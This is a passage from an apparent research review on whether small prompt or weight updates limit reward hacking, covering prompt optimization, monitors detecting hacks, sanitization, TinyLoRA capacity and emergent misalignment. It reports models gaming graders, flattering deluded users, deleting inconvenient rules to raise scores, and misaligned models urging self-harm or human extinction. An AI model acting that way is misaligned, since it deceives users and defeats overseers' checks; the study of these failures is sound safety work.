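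A model that hacks Hinted MMLU by always following the hints, and answers 78% of the other questions correctly, has a proxy reward of 0.89 and a true reward of 0.39. If it ignored the hints and answered 78% of all questions correctly, its true reward would be 0.78.

These eight prompts show what a prompt can do, but they are not typical of what a run finds. They all came from runs in which Biddulph and Carroll told the optimizer model to look for reward hacks, and in five of those runs it also saw answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning. In the Word Chain runs where the optimizer was told to look for hacks but saw no such answers, the final prompts caused hacking 47% of the time on average, with a true reward of 0.39. Across the three tasks, runs of this kind generally raised the hacking rate and lowered true reward.

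Without the suggestion, optimizer models usually discovered the rule in Hinted MMLU quickly, but in each of the other two tasks, only one of nine runs produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60%. Biddulph and Carroll think the optimizer models' own alignment training made them less likely to write hacking instructions. If so, the protection came from the optimizer model, since the set of possible prompts was the same with and without the suggestion. A developer would lose that protection by using an optimizer model more likely to write such instructions.

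### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same executor with reinforcement learning on the same rewards. They used LoRA at rank 32 with no KL penalty, so they compared a prompt with a low-rank update rather than with full training.

Both methods produced policies that hacked often. In Targeted Sycophancy, every reinforcement learning checkpoint hacked at least 20% of the time, and some hacked more than 80% of the time. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher proxy reward than any prompt in two of the three tasks, but it used roughly 20 to 160 times as many answers from the executor as prompting did. The lower scores from prompting could therefore reflect a smaller policy class, less search or both.

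In Word Chain, at least part of the gap came from the search. Showing the optimizer model the trained policy's answers raised the final proxy reward by 0.18, although the set of possible prompts hadn't changed. The main comparison between the two methods matches policies by hacking rate, so it doesn't show which method gives the higher true reward at equal proxy reward.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 32 real regulations as they stood before officials closed known loopholes. They rewarded strategies that led to good simulated outcomes for the person or company following the rules, and gave each method the same number of answers from the same base model. The table shows the share of those loopholes that each method rediscovered.

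| Method | Changes weights? | Loopholes rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 61% |
| Sampling from the original model | No | 54% |
| EvoPrompt, an evolutionary search | No | 53% |
| Repeated prompting with a growing list of closed loopholes | No | 43% |

Keeping the weights fixed only slightly reduced the number of loopholes found. Sampling from the original model without feedback found nearly as many as reinforcement learning did, so the model could evidently produce most of these exploits before any optimization. However, the experiment measured discovery, and a method that finds a loophole once may not produce a policy that uses it regularly.

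### Reading the hack in the prompt

The clearest advantage of prompt optimization was that people and other models could see what the optimizer had found. Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5 as a monitor to look for a statement of the hack, either in the optimized prompt or in the written reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement learning. They measured recall, the share of hacking answers for which the monitor found such a statement.

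Among models that hacked often, the monitor's recall was higher in all three tasks when it read prompts than when it read the reasoning of trained models. The gap was largest in Word Chain, where, at similar hacking rates, the monitor caught 93% of hacks from prompts written with the hacking suggestion and about 1% from trained models' reasoning. The suggestion probably raised recall, because an optimizer model told to find hacks may describe them more openly. In the one Word Chain run that hacked often without the suggestion, recall from prompts was only 32%. In Hinted MMLU, though, the suggestion made almost no difference to recall.

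The gap in Targeted Sycophancy depends partly on the monitor. GPT-5 found the hack in 45% of reasoning texts from the models that hacked most, but Biddulph and Carroll estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found it in about 75%. The two monitors disagreed on 18% of reasoning texts but only 4% of prompts. Reasoning often describes something that looks like hacking without giving the motive, whereas a prompt usually states the hack as a direct order.

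A monitor is less useful if it also flags harmless prompts. In Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain, the monitor flagged only about 5% of the prompts that seldom caused hacking. In Hinted MMLU it flagged 54%, but most of those prompts did contain an instruction to hack, which the executor failed to follow reliably. One type of hint was a fake earlier answer, and the user's message told the model not to anchor on it. When Biddulph and Carroll removed that line for one optimized prompt, the prompt's proxy reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

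They deliberately chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning, the case where monitoring the reasoning works worst. For a complicated exploit in a coding task, they expect prompts to be about as revealing as reasoning, not necessarily more.

A prompt also doesn't need to mention a hack that the model already performs. In an early version of Word Chain, the executor rarely criticized its own answers under any prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't tell it not to. Some of them caused hacking indirectly, by requiring every chain to have exactly three words and forbidding weak links. The executor usually gave a three-word chain with a weak link and didn't mention the weakness.

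### Prompt sanitization

Once someone has found the hack in an optimized prompt, they can delete it and keep the rest, which Biddulph and Carroll call sanitization. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each prompt with a description of the hack and asked it to remove any instructions that would cause the hack. Proxy reward fell, true reward rose and hacking became less common.

They also tried a generic description, which defined hacking only as exploiting a flaw in how answers are evaluated. That worked about as well in two of the tasks but not in Word Chain:

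| Word Chain prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 0.39 | 47% |
| Sanitized with a description of the hack | 0.49 | 25% |
| Sanitized with a generic description | 0.41 | 43% |

The first two true rewards have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.03, so Word Chain alone is modest evidence that sanitization raises true reward. The generic version failed because Gemini wasn't told that every user had asked for criticism, so it didn't identify an instruction to leave out criticism as a problem. A person who knew the task would probably have noticed the conflict.

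Deleting the main instruction sometimes made hacking less frequent but didn't stop it, because the rest of the prompt still encouraged it. One prompt still described the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script," which made it copy answers from the script more often. Another told the executor to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance," which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

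Sanitization repairs a prompt after optimization, so it helps only if someone inspects the prompt before deployment. Prompts still have an advantage over weight updates, because a developer can't simply delete the part of a weight update that causes hacking.

### A production case

Biddulph and Carroll planted their flaws on purpose, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes hacking that arose by accident in a commercial contract-review system. A model flagged clauses that broke company policy and explained why, and an AI judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. An optimizer model repeatedly rewrote the reviewing model's prompt to raise the judge's scores.

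The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer model eventually added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying bad clauses stayed flat. This was reward hacking without overoptimization, since the quality that mattered did not fall.

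The numbers are rough because they come from single runs on private data, and the sets of contracts scored this way had at most 19 cases each. No single number of cases up to 19 could produce both percentages, so the two rates were probably calculated from different numbers of explanations.

In another incident, a data-processing bug had labeled contracts that lacked required tax clauses as acceptable, so the system lost points whenever it correctly reported a missing clause. The optimizer model responded by removing the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the system worse at its task.

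### Why a limit on prompt length doesn't limit behavior

A cap on prompt length reduces the number of policies the search can choose from. This makes it harder to fit noise in a small sample, as the bounds for limited data showed. But the cap doesn't limit how far any of those policies can be from the starting model. Wahi therefore separates limits on the text from limits on behavior, and notes that the bound on how much the proxy's error can grow applies only to the second kind.

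In Hinted MMLU, one type of hint was a fake piece of grading code that contained the wrong answer. Biddulph and Carroll shortened the best prompt for this hint from 742 characters to 208, and its proxy reward fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Suppose that a model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time without such an instruction and 98% of the time with it. On hinted questions, the KL divergence between the two policies is then at least

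$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.10} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.90} \approx 2.2,$$

which is about the most that best-of-*n* can produce with 23 draws. Two short sentences are enough because the frozen model can already recognize code and copy an answer from it. The prompt only has to tell it when to do so.

Long passages can also have almost no effect. Cutting the best Word Chain prompt from 1,787 characters to 663 changed its proxy reward from 0.63 to 0.65.

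A tight cap on prompt length might exclude an elaborate exploit but still allow a crude one. The best Targeted Sycophancy prompt, which told the model how to recognize trusting users and what to say to them, still had 1,927 characters after shortening, so a 300-character limit would exclude it. That limit would still allow an instruction to agree with all users, which some of the optimized prompts included.

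Limits on editing have the same weakness. The system in Wahi's production report allowed at most two changes to the instructions and one new example at each step, and an AI reviewer also had to approve them. Six revisions that passed both checks still lowered measured performance, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system reversed them only after running the revised prompts and measuring the results. A limit on each step also doesn't prevent many small changes from adding up, and a single edit can replace a large block of text.

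In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) tested a rule against unnecessary changes more directly. They optimized 148 prompts whose requirements GPT-4o sometimes failed to meet, such as a minimum number of sentences. Optimizers could game these requirements by rewriting them. One changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65," which made passing more likely but added a constraint the user hadn't asked for. An AI judge flagged prompts with such changes.

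| Prompts | Average length compared with the original | Passed all 20 trials | Flagged as hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | | 12.8% |
| TextGrad, an older optimizer | 14.7 times | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 times | 82.4% | 37.2% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 2.2 times | 75.7% | 31% |

The minimal-change rule roughly halved the length of PrefPO's prompts but lowered the share of flagged prompts by only 6 points, which could be chance in a sample of this size. It also lowered the pass rate by nearly 7 points. The difference between TextGrad and PrefPO is much larger. TextGrad's prompts were more than twice as likely to be flagged as hacks, even though the two methods had nearly equal pass rates and both could write any text. The search method can evidently matter a great deal even when the policy class is the same. The exact rates are less reliable, because the judge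 also flagged 12.8% of unoptimized prompts.

To limit changes in behavior, a developer has to measure them. This is fairly easy when only the prompt changes, because the same frozen model can compute an answer's probability under both the old prompt and the new one. The developer can use those probabilities to estimate the KL divergence between the two policies. Some commercial services, however, don't provide the token probabilities this requires.

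## What very small updates can and cannot learn

A restriction that prevents a model from learning exploits may also prevent it from learning behavior the developer wants. Math problems with known answers are useful for measuring this effect. The reward is almost always right, so a lower score after a small update means the model learned less.

### Reinforcement learning with 13 numbers

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TinyLoRA on 7,500 grade-school math problems. For reinforcement learning, they used no KL penalty. The model wrote four answers to each problem in each of three passes, and an answer earned a reward only if its result matched the correct one exactly. For supervised training, the model learned to predict written solutions token by token. At every update size, they tried seven learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and kept the one with the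 best average over three random seeds.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training even a single parameter with reinforcement learning improved performance by about 4 points. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

The size of these gains is less certain than the ranking of the two methods. Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88.2%, taken from an earlier paper, for the same untrained model on the same benchmark. From that baseline, 91% would be a gain of about 3 points instead of 15, and both supervised models would score lower than the untrained one. Different prompts or grading probably explain the difference between the two baselines. If so, some of the 15 points may come from learning to present answers the way the grader expects.

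### How much of the full gain survives

In a harder test, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult problems and averaged accuracy over six math benchmarks. The share of the gain that a small update keeps is its improvement over the untrained model, divided by the improvement from full training. The shares below are calculated from their averages.

| Model | Untrained | Full training | Share kept with 13–16 numbers | With 196–252 | With 392–504 | With 100,000–130,000 |
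|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 48.0 | 29% | 80% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 55.2 | 66% | 87% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 59.5 | | 29% | 70% | 80% |

With an update of 196 numbers, the general 7B model gets 87% of the gain from full training, and the math model gets 29%. Small test sets don't explain the difference, because the shares are 90% and 31% without the two benchmarks that have only 30 and 40 problems. Full training improved the math model more than the general model (22 points against 15), but the 196-number update improved it less (6.5 points against 12.9). Doubling the update to 392 numbers raised the math model's share from 29% to 70%, a jump so steep that it could reflect one poorly tuned setting. Each share also compares two implementations, because the scores for untrained models and full training come from the earlier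 paper.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) give reasons in *How Low Can You Go* to doubt that math models are harder to tune by training only a few numbers. They trained ten models, sharing one short vector of numbers across all the adapted matrices. The table shows gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, when the model samples its answers at random. The percentages are shares of the gain from rank-32 LoRA.

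| Model | 4 numbers | 256 numbers | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9 points (24%) | 16.9 points (59%) | 28.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.5 points (28%) | 21.7 points (71%) | 30.4 points |

Here the math model keeps a slightly larger share of the gain. The instruction-tuned 7B model gained only 2.9 points even from LoRA, whereas full training added 13.6 points on the same benchmark in the figures Morris and colleagues use. Evidently, both how much an instruction-tuned model has left to learn and what share of that a small update keeps depend on how the model is tested.

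These updates may work partly by making the model less random. Without an update, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 44.9% of MATH-500 with random sampling. Always picking the most probable next token, which requires no training, raised that to 64.2%. Training four parameters added 8.5 points under random sampling but only about 3 when the model always picked the most probable token.

### Qwen and other model families

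Morris and colleagues brought Qwen3-8B to 94.7% on the grade-school problems by training only 13 parameters. Llama reached 85% with about 500 and barely improved with fewer than five. They estimate that Qwen needs about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama for the same performance, and suggest that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main reinforcement learning experiments because Qwen's developers had pretrained it on data that improves math, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

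Kulkarni and colleagues found an even sharper divide. On Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training up to four parameters with TinyLoRA changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points on either of the two main benchmarks. Rank-32 LoRA raised Llama and Mistral by about 19 points on the grade-school problems, so these two models could learn the task, but not through the few directions available in TinyLoRA.

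Their experiments also help separate the limits of the policy class from those of the search. Besides ordinary reinforcement learning, they used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores from settings of the few numbers already tested and uses it to choose the next setting. Both methods searched the same directions with about the same number of sampled answers. With two numbers on Qwen2.5-7B, Bayesian optimization gained 7.1 points on MATH-500 and reinforcement learning only 2.2, so the class contained better policies than reinforcement learning found. On the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models, Bayesian optimization did no better than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the class itself was the limit.

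Training with a small update may avoid reward hacking under one optimizer but not under a better one. The guarantee about nested policy classes doesn't apply in this setup either, because Kulkarni and colleagues draw new random directions for each update size, so the policies reachable with two numbers don't include those reachable with one.

Zhu and colleagues also found that search was a bottleneck. Their TinyLoRA students earned about 10% more reward in math when they learned from a teacher's token probabilities than when they trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. The compressed students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, which extends the evidence to programming, general knowledge and database queries. However, all four teachers and their students came from one 4-billion-parameter model.

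Those percentages are shares of full training's accuracy, which are higher than shares of its accuracy gain would be. By the same measure, the 196-number update to Qwen2.5-7B-Math reaches 73%, but the untrained model is already at 63%.

### Bits in rewards, demonstrations and preferences

To explain why reinforcement learning works with so few numbers, Morris and colleagues compare how much information each kind of training supplies. If a share $p$ of answers is correct, a pass-or-fail reward carries

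$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per answer. That is never more than 1, and it falls from 0.80 at 76% correct to 0.44 at 91%. Their whole run on the grade-school problems scored 90,000 answers, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits.

A demonstration carries information in every token, including the author's wording and layout. Supervised training gives the model no way to tell which of these features matter, so it has to learn them all. In reinforcement learning, features that help are correlated with reward, and the rest average out over many sampled answers. Morris and colleagues therefore hypothesize that supervised training needs a larger update because it has to store many irrelevant details.

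Thinking Machines made a similar calculation for a run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the rewards supplied 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Rank-1 LoRA matched full training in the company's reinforcement learning experiments. In supervised training, low-rank updates fell behind after enough data, and lower ranks fell behind sooner.

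The argument explains why a rank-1 update is enough better than it explains why 13 numbers are. Those 13 numbers hold 208 bits, a tiny fraction of the 90,000 bits the rewards could provide, so the update must discard nearly all of that information. Such a small update can work only if the useful change is very simple for this particular model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for instance toward longer answers.

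Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained the same LoRA update on three-digit addition using either supervised training on demonstrations or reinforcement learning from rewards. At equal accuracy, supervised training had stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as reinforcement learning had. They also hid random numbers in some of the answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit hidden numbers and 60% in the eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never earned a reward by guessing a hidden number.

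**Preference data fall between demonstrations and pass-or-fail rewards.** A label that marks the better of two answers carries at most one bit, like a pass-or-fail reward. If random errors reverse a quarter of the labels, each carries at most 0.19 bits about the true preference. But direct preference optimization (DPO) also changes the probabilities of two complete answers, often written by another model, so it can teach wording as a demonstration does. Reinforcement learning with a reward model scores only answers that the policy wrote. If less informative training signals need smaller updates, reinforcement learning should work with smaller updates than DPO needs, but this is a conjecture.

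Experiments on preference tuning haven't tested updates nearly as small as those tested on math. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, ran more than 300 experiments and named adapter rank as one factor that alignment is sensitive to, but they mainly compared datasets, models, and two training methods, supervised training and DPO. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares ranks 16 and 64 in DPO on four models and reports roughly the same results for both. Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, held the number of LoRA parameters fixed and varied their location. Models with these parameters concentrated in the middle layers predicted new preferences better than models with them spread over all layers, but the effect on generated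 text was less consistent.

A rank-16 update to every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model still has more than 40 million parameters. The closest result at a much smaller size is the merging experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which 1,445 coefficients nearly matched full DPO, but those coefficients combined experts that already had the desired skills.

### Behaviors that may not fit

The clearest limit is on **new knowledge**. A random eight-digit number takes about 27 bits to store, so 13 parameters of 16 bits each could hold at most seven such numbers. They would probably hold fewer in practice, since Tan and colleagues found that LoRA stores only 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At that rate, 13 parameters would hold one such number, though TinyLoRA's rate may differ.

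Larger updates can also have too little capacity. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) tested how well models memorize arbitrary pairings. In one setting, the loss stayed 3.15 nats above its ideal value with rank-256 LoRA, compared with 1.47 with full training. In image models, steering vectors had similar trouble with the faces of unfamiliar people.

How much an update can store also depends on its type and where it is placed. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA on a small model's feed-forward layers stored about 50% more than LoRA with the same number of parameters on its attention layers. A soft prompt stored only a sixteenth as much as LoRA of the same size. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor guide even to how much an update can memorize.

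**Context-dependent rules** may be harder to learn than rules that apply everywhere, but the evidence is mixed. An example is "be brief, unless the user asks for detail." *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from the fact that a model's preference for one next token over another is linear in its final activation $h(x)$:

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = \langle h(x), v \rangle,$$

where $v$ depends only on the two tokens. A steering vector $\delta$ added at this point changes the difference by $\langle \delta, v \rangle$, whatever the prompt. If the model starts out indifferent in two situations and the rule calls for opposite choices, no single $\delta$ can produce both. *MetaSteer* proposes a low-rank change that varies with the context instead.

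The limit is strict only at the last layer. Constant vectors added at earlier layers can affect different prompts differently. For example, they helped an image model write different words in different images. Meral and colleagues also compared steering vectors with LoRA updates of the same size in image and video models and detected no advantage for LoRA, so those tasks apparently didn't need an update that varies with the input.

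TinyLoRA changes one matrix's output by $U\Sigma R\,(V^{\top}x)$, so the change depends on the input $x$ only through $V^{\top}x$, which is two numbers at the usual setting of $r = 2$. A model has around 200 such matrices, which together respond to far more features of the input, so whether they can learn a particular rule has to be tested. The math results are only weak evidence on this, because the same style of working suits nearly every problem.

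**Learning several preferences at once** requires several independent adjustments. With $u$ trained numbers, a policy can vary at most $u$ qualities independently. For example, if a single trained number makes answers both warmer and longer, a developer can't get the warmth without the length. Thirteen numbers are enough for a handful of qualities in principle, but only if random directions happen to separate those qualities, and I conjecture that they often won't.

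Some of this difficulty comes from the training objective and would remain with a full update. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that DPO assumes a single reward, so it learns one fixed compromise between competing preferences.

*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives weak evidence that small updates also fail to learn minority opinions. Its experiments mostly used small classifiers trained on examples that several people had labeled. Under full training, the loss fell on all examples, but under LoRA it rose on those that annotators disagreed about. Ignoring the disputed labels is what the defense is supposed to achieve if they were mistakes, but it is a drawback if they reflected a real difference in what people want.

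### When the exploit is already in the model

Small updates work well when the model can already do most of what it is being trained to do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

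*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether training brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one. The method counts the bits needed to encode the training data example by example as the model learns, then subtracts the bits needed with the finished model. The difference measures what the model absorbed. Using this measure, *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes takes only a single example.

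The same would presumably hold for exploits, which is the central difficulty with the defense. If 13 numbers can bring out a skill that a model already has, they may also bring out a hack it already has. Limiting the update should work best against exploits the model would have to be taught. But reinforcement learning seldom teaches those in one step, whatever the size of the update, because it can reward only what the model already produces, as the hidden numbers showed. The exploits it does find are ones the model sometimes tries on its own, and making these more frequent may take very little information. A restriction could still block a hack that develops over many stages, each a little further from the original model.

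Morris and colleagues suggest that their gains may come from a change in style toward longer answers. Longer answers help in math, but a policy can also use them to exploit a reward model that overrates length.

Direct evidence is available for larger updates. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on preference data with a known bias, and restricting the update to rank-32 LoRA barely changed how strongly the model showed that bias. On two measures of the bias, full DPO scored 0.96 and 0.99, and LoRA scored 0.95 and 0.99. KL from the starting model was also nearly the same, at 0.037 and 0.038. Correcting the training objective for the bias had a much larger effect, lowering the scores to 0.55 and 0.62 with full training and to 0.53 and 0.59 with LoRA. The comparison used a single random seed, and rank-32 LoRA trains far more than 13 numbers.

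The evidence for smaller updates is indirect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering vectors can cause broadly harmful behavior. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), researchers trained a single vector to steer a model away from reward hacking. A vector pointing in the opposite direction might encourage hacking, but this is a conjecture.

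### Larger models need smaller updates

A fixed limit on trained parameters probably becomes weaker as models grow. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. On average across six benchmarks, training 16 parameters kept 29% of the gain for the 3-billion-parameter model, while training 13 kept 66% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They expect that training a handful of parameters may be enough for trillion-parameter models to learn many tasks.

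*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes a similar trend with supervised training. Training on just 29 worked solutions from a stronger model substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, but did little for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions or made them worse. Rank-1 LoRA also greatly improved the 32-billion-parameter version.

If exploits follow the same trend, a limit that keeps a small model from hacking could let a larger one hack freely. A developer would have to lower the limit for each larger model and couldn't set it from tests on a smaller one.

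Limiting the size of an update helps only if the smallest update that produces the wanted behavior is smaller than the smallest one that produces the exploit. Morris and colleagues measured the first threshold for math. Researchers could measure the second by adding a loophole, as Deng and colleagues did, and increasing the number of trained parameters until the model starts using it. The exploit may well need the smaller update when the goal is subtle and the exploit is crude, as when a model should give honest feedback but the reward favors praise.

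## When a low-rank update misbehaves more broadly than a full one

Small updates are appealing partly because people assume that a model that has changed less will also misbehave less. A good test of that assumption is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by training GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

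Researchers can measure the narrow fault (insecure code) separately from the broad one (malicious answers to ordinary questions), and check whether a smaller update reduces both. The original experiments couldn't show whether it does. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of follow-up questions from the same team, notes that all their open models had used LoRA, and suggests trying full fine-tuning and other ranks.

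### LoRA and full training on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, updating either a rank-32 LoRA or all the weights. As a control, they trained on safe answers to the same requests. They then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An AI judge rated each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

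The table shows the share of misaligned answers. Each figure covers 3,200 answers from four training runs.

| Starting model | LoRA, insecure code | LoRA, safe code | Full training, insecure code | Full training, safe code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Base | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When training started from the instruction-tuned model, LoRA produced about ten times as many misaligned answers as full training. But LoRA's rate of misaligned answers ranged from 0.1% to 5.5% across five random seeds, including one not in the table, and the lowest run was no worse than its safe-code control.

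The tenfold gap is partly an artifact of how the models answered. After full training, the model often replied to ordinary questions with code, which the misalignment measure doesn't count. In one run, 702 of 800 answers were code and only 87 were coherent prose. One of those 87 (1.1%) was misaligned, compared with 6.1% of the coherent prose answers from the LoRA model with the same seed. That is still a large difference, but it rests on a single misaligned answer from the fully trained model. Drake and Eberstadt also fully trained a coding version of the model and asked it to reason before answering, which made about 90% of its answers prose. At most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

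### Rank or amount of training

At a fixed learning rate, broad misalignment fell as LoRA rank rose:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Answers with insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The figures in the last column rise unevenly with rank, mostly because the model wrote code more often at higher ranks. The rise doesn't show that higher ranks learned the narrow fault better, since 10.3% of coherent code answers were insecure at rank 1 and 10.2% at rank 64.

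Drake and Eberstadt interpret the fall in misalignment as an effect of training dose, meaning rank and learning rate together. When they repeated ranks 1 and 64 at two other learning rates, every rank-64 run reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 run. At the lowest learning rate, the rank-1 model was less misaligned than the rank-64 model because it had learned almost nothing.

Training loss measures how well the model has fitted the bad examples, so comparing runs at equal loss is like comparing policies at equal proxy reward. The table sorts the runs by loss and adds the three full-training runs with losses in the same range.

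| Update | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.254 | 0% |
| Full | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.202 | 1.1% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.198 | 15.8% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.179 | 19.6% |
| Full | $10^{-5}$ | 0.178 | 1.6% |
| Full | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.159 | 3.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.155 | 8.1% |
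| LoRA, rank 64 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.145 | 3.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.142 | 1.7% |

The six LoRA runs form a single curve that rises and then falls. Broad misalignment might appear partway through learning the task and fade as the fit improves, whatever the rank. No rank-1 run reached the same loss as a rank-64 run, so these data can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of fit.

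Full training produced much less misalignment than LoRA at each of the three losses where the methods can be compared, so it does not follow that curve. Each row is a single run, but this comparison is better evidence that the type of update matters in itself than the rank results are.

### Broad change as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to how complicated a weight change each behavior requires. Before the harmful training starts, the model can already play a malicious persona. Strengthening that persona in all contexts takes only a simple change to the weights and makes insecure code somewhat more likely. Writing insecure code while otherwise behaving normally takes a more complicated change. When capacity is limited, strengthening the persona is the easier way to lower the loss. With enough capacity, the optimizer can learn the more complicated change, and the persona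 is no longer useful.

To test this, they estimated a persona direction $\hat{P}$ by subtracting the model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. They then measured how the training loss $L$ changes as activations $h$ move along it:

$$\left.\frac{d}{da}\,L(h + a\hat{P})\right|_{a=0}.$$

A negative slope means that becoming more malicious lowers the loss. Before training, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about zero for a random direction. After full training it was −0.004, so becoming more malicious barely lowered the loss. But the slope on safe code before training was −0.37. Most of the initial benefit therefore did not depend on security flaws, and the persona direction may partly represent something useful for writing code in general.

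Interventions during training give stronger support. Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from the activations throughout rank-32 training, then tested the model with its activations unaltered. Over three seeds, 0.8 to 1.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.4 to 6.0% when they removed a random direction. In another experiment, they added text to the training prompts that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. None of the 800 answers was misaligned in any of three runs. However, the added text also cut the share of insecure code from about 27% to 10%, so the model learned less of the narrow behavior too.

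A smaller change spread over all the weights evidently doesn't have the same effect as a low-rank one, so the size of the change doesn't explain the results. When Drake and Eberstadt penalized full training for moving the weights far from their starting values, the misalignment rate stayed at about 1% or below, even with a penalty strong enough to eliminate the insecure code.

Other work supports part of this account. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that harmful training moves a model toward general misalignment more easily than toward a fault confined to one subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that stayed better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. If a precise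 solution was available, changing the schedule was not enough to reach it.

### When full training spreads misbehavior too

Full training protected the model only when the harm in the data was hidden. Bad medical advice, which is openly harmful, caused broad misalignment under both methods. The table shows single runs from the instruction-tuned model.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full training |
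|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Drake and Eberstadt propose that bad medical advice is already close to general misbehavior, so training on it makes a model misbehave generally even when the update has plenty of capacity. They propose that insecure code is further away, so training on it has this effect only when the update's capacity is limited. They acknowledge that their direct measurements of this distance are weak. How explicit the harm is doesn't predict the result, since advice about extreme sports was rated the most openly harmful but led to only 6.4% misaligned answers under full training.

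Removing the persona direction does not always reduce misalignment either. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed activations away from that direction during full training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 19% to 28%, and in a 7-billion-parameter model from 24% to 50%. They suggest that the optimizer overcompensated for the push.

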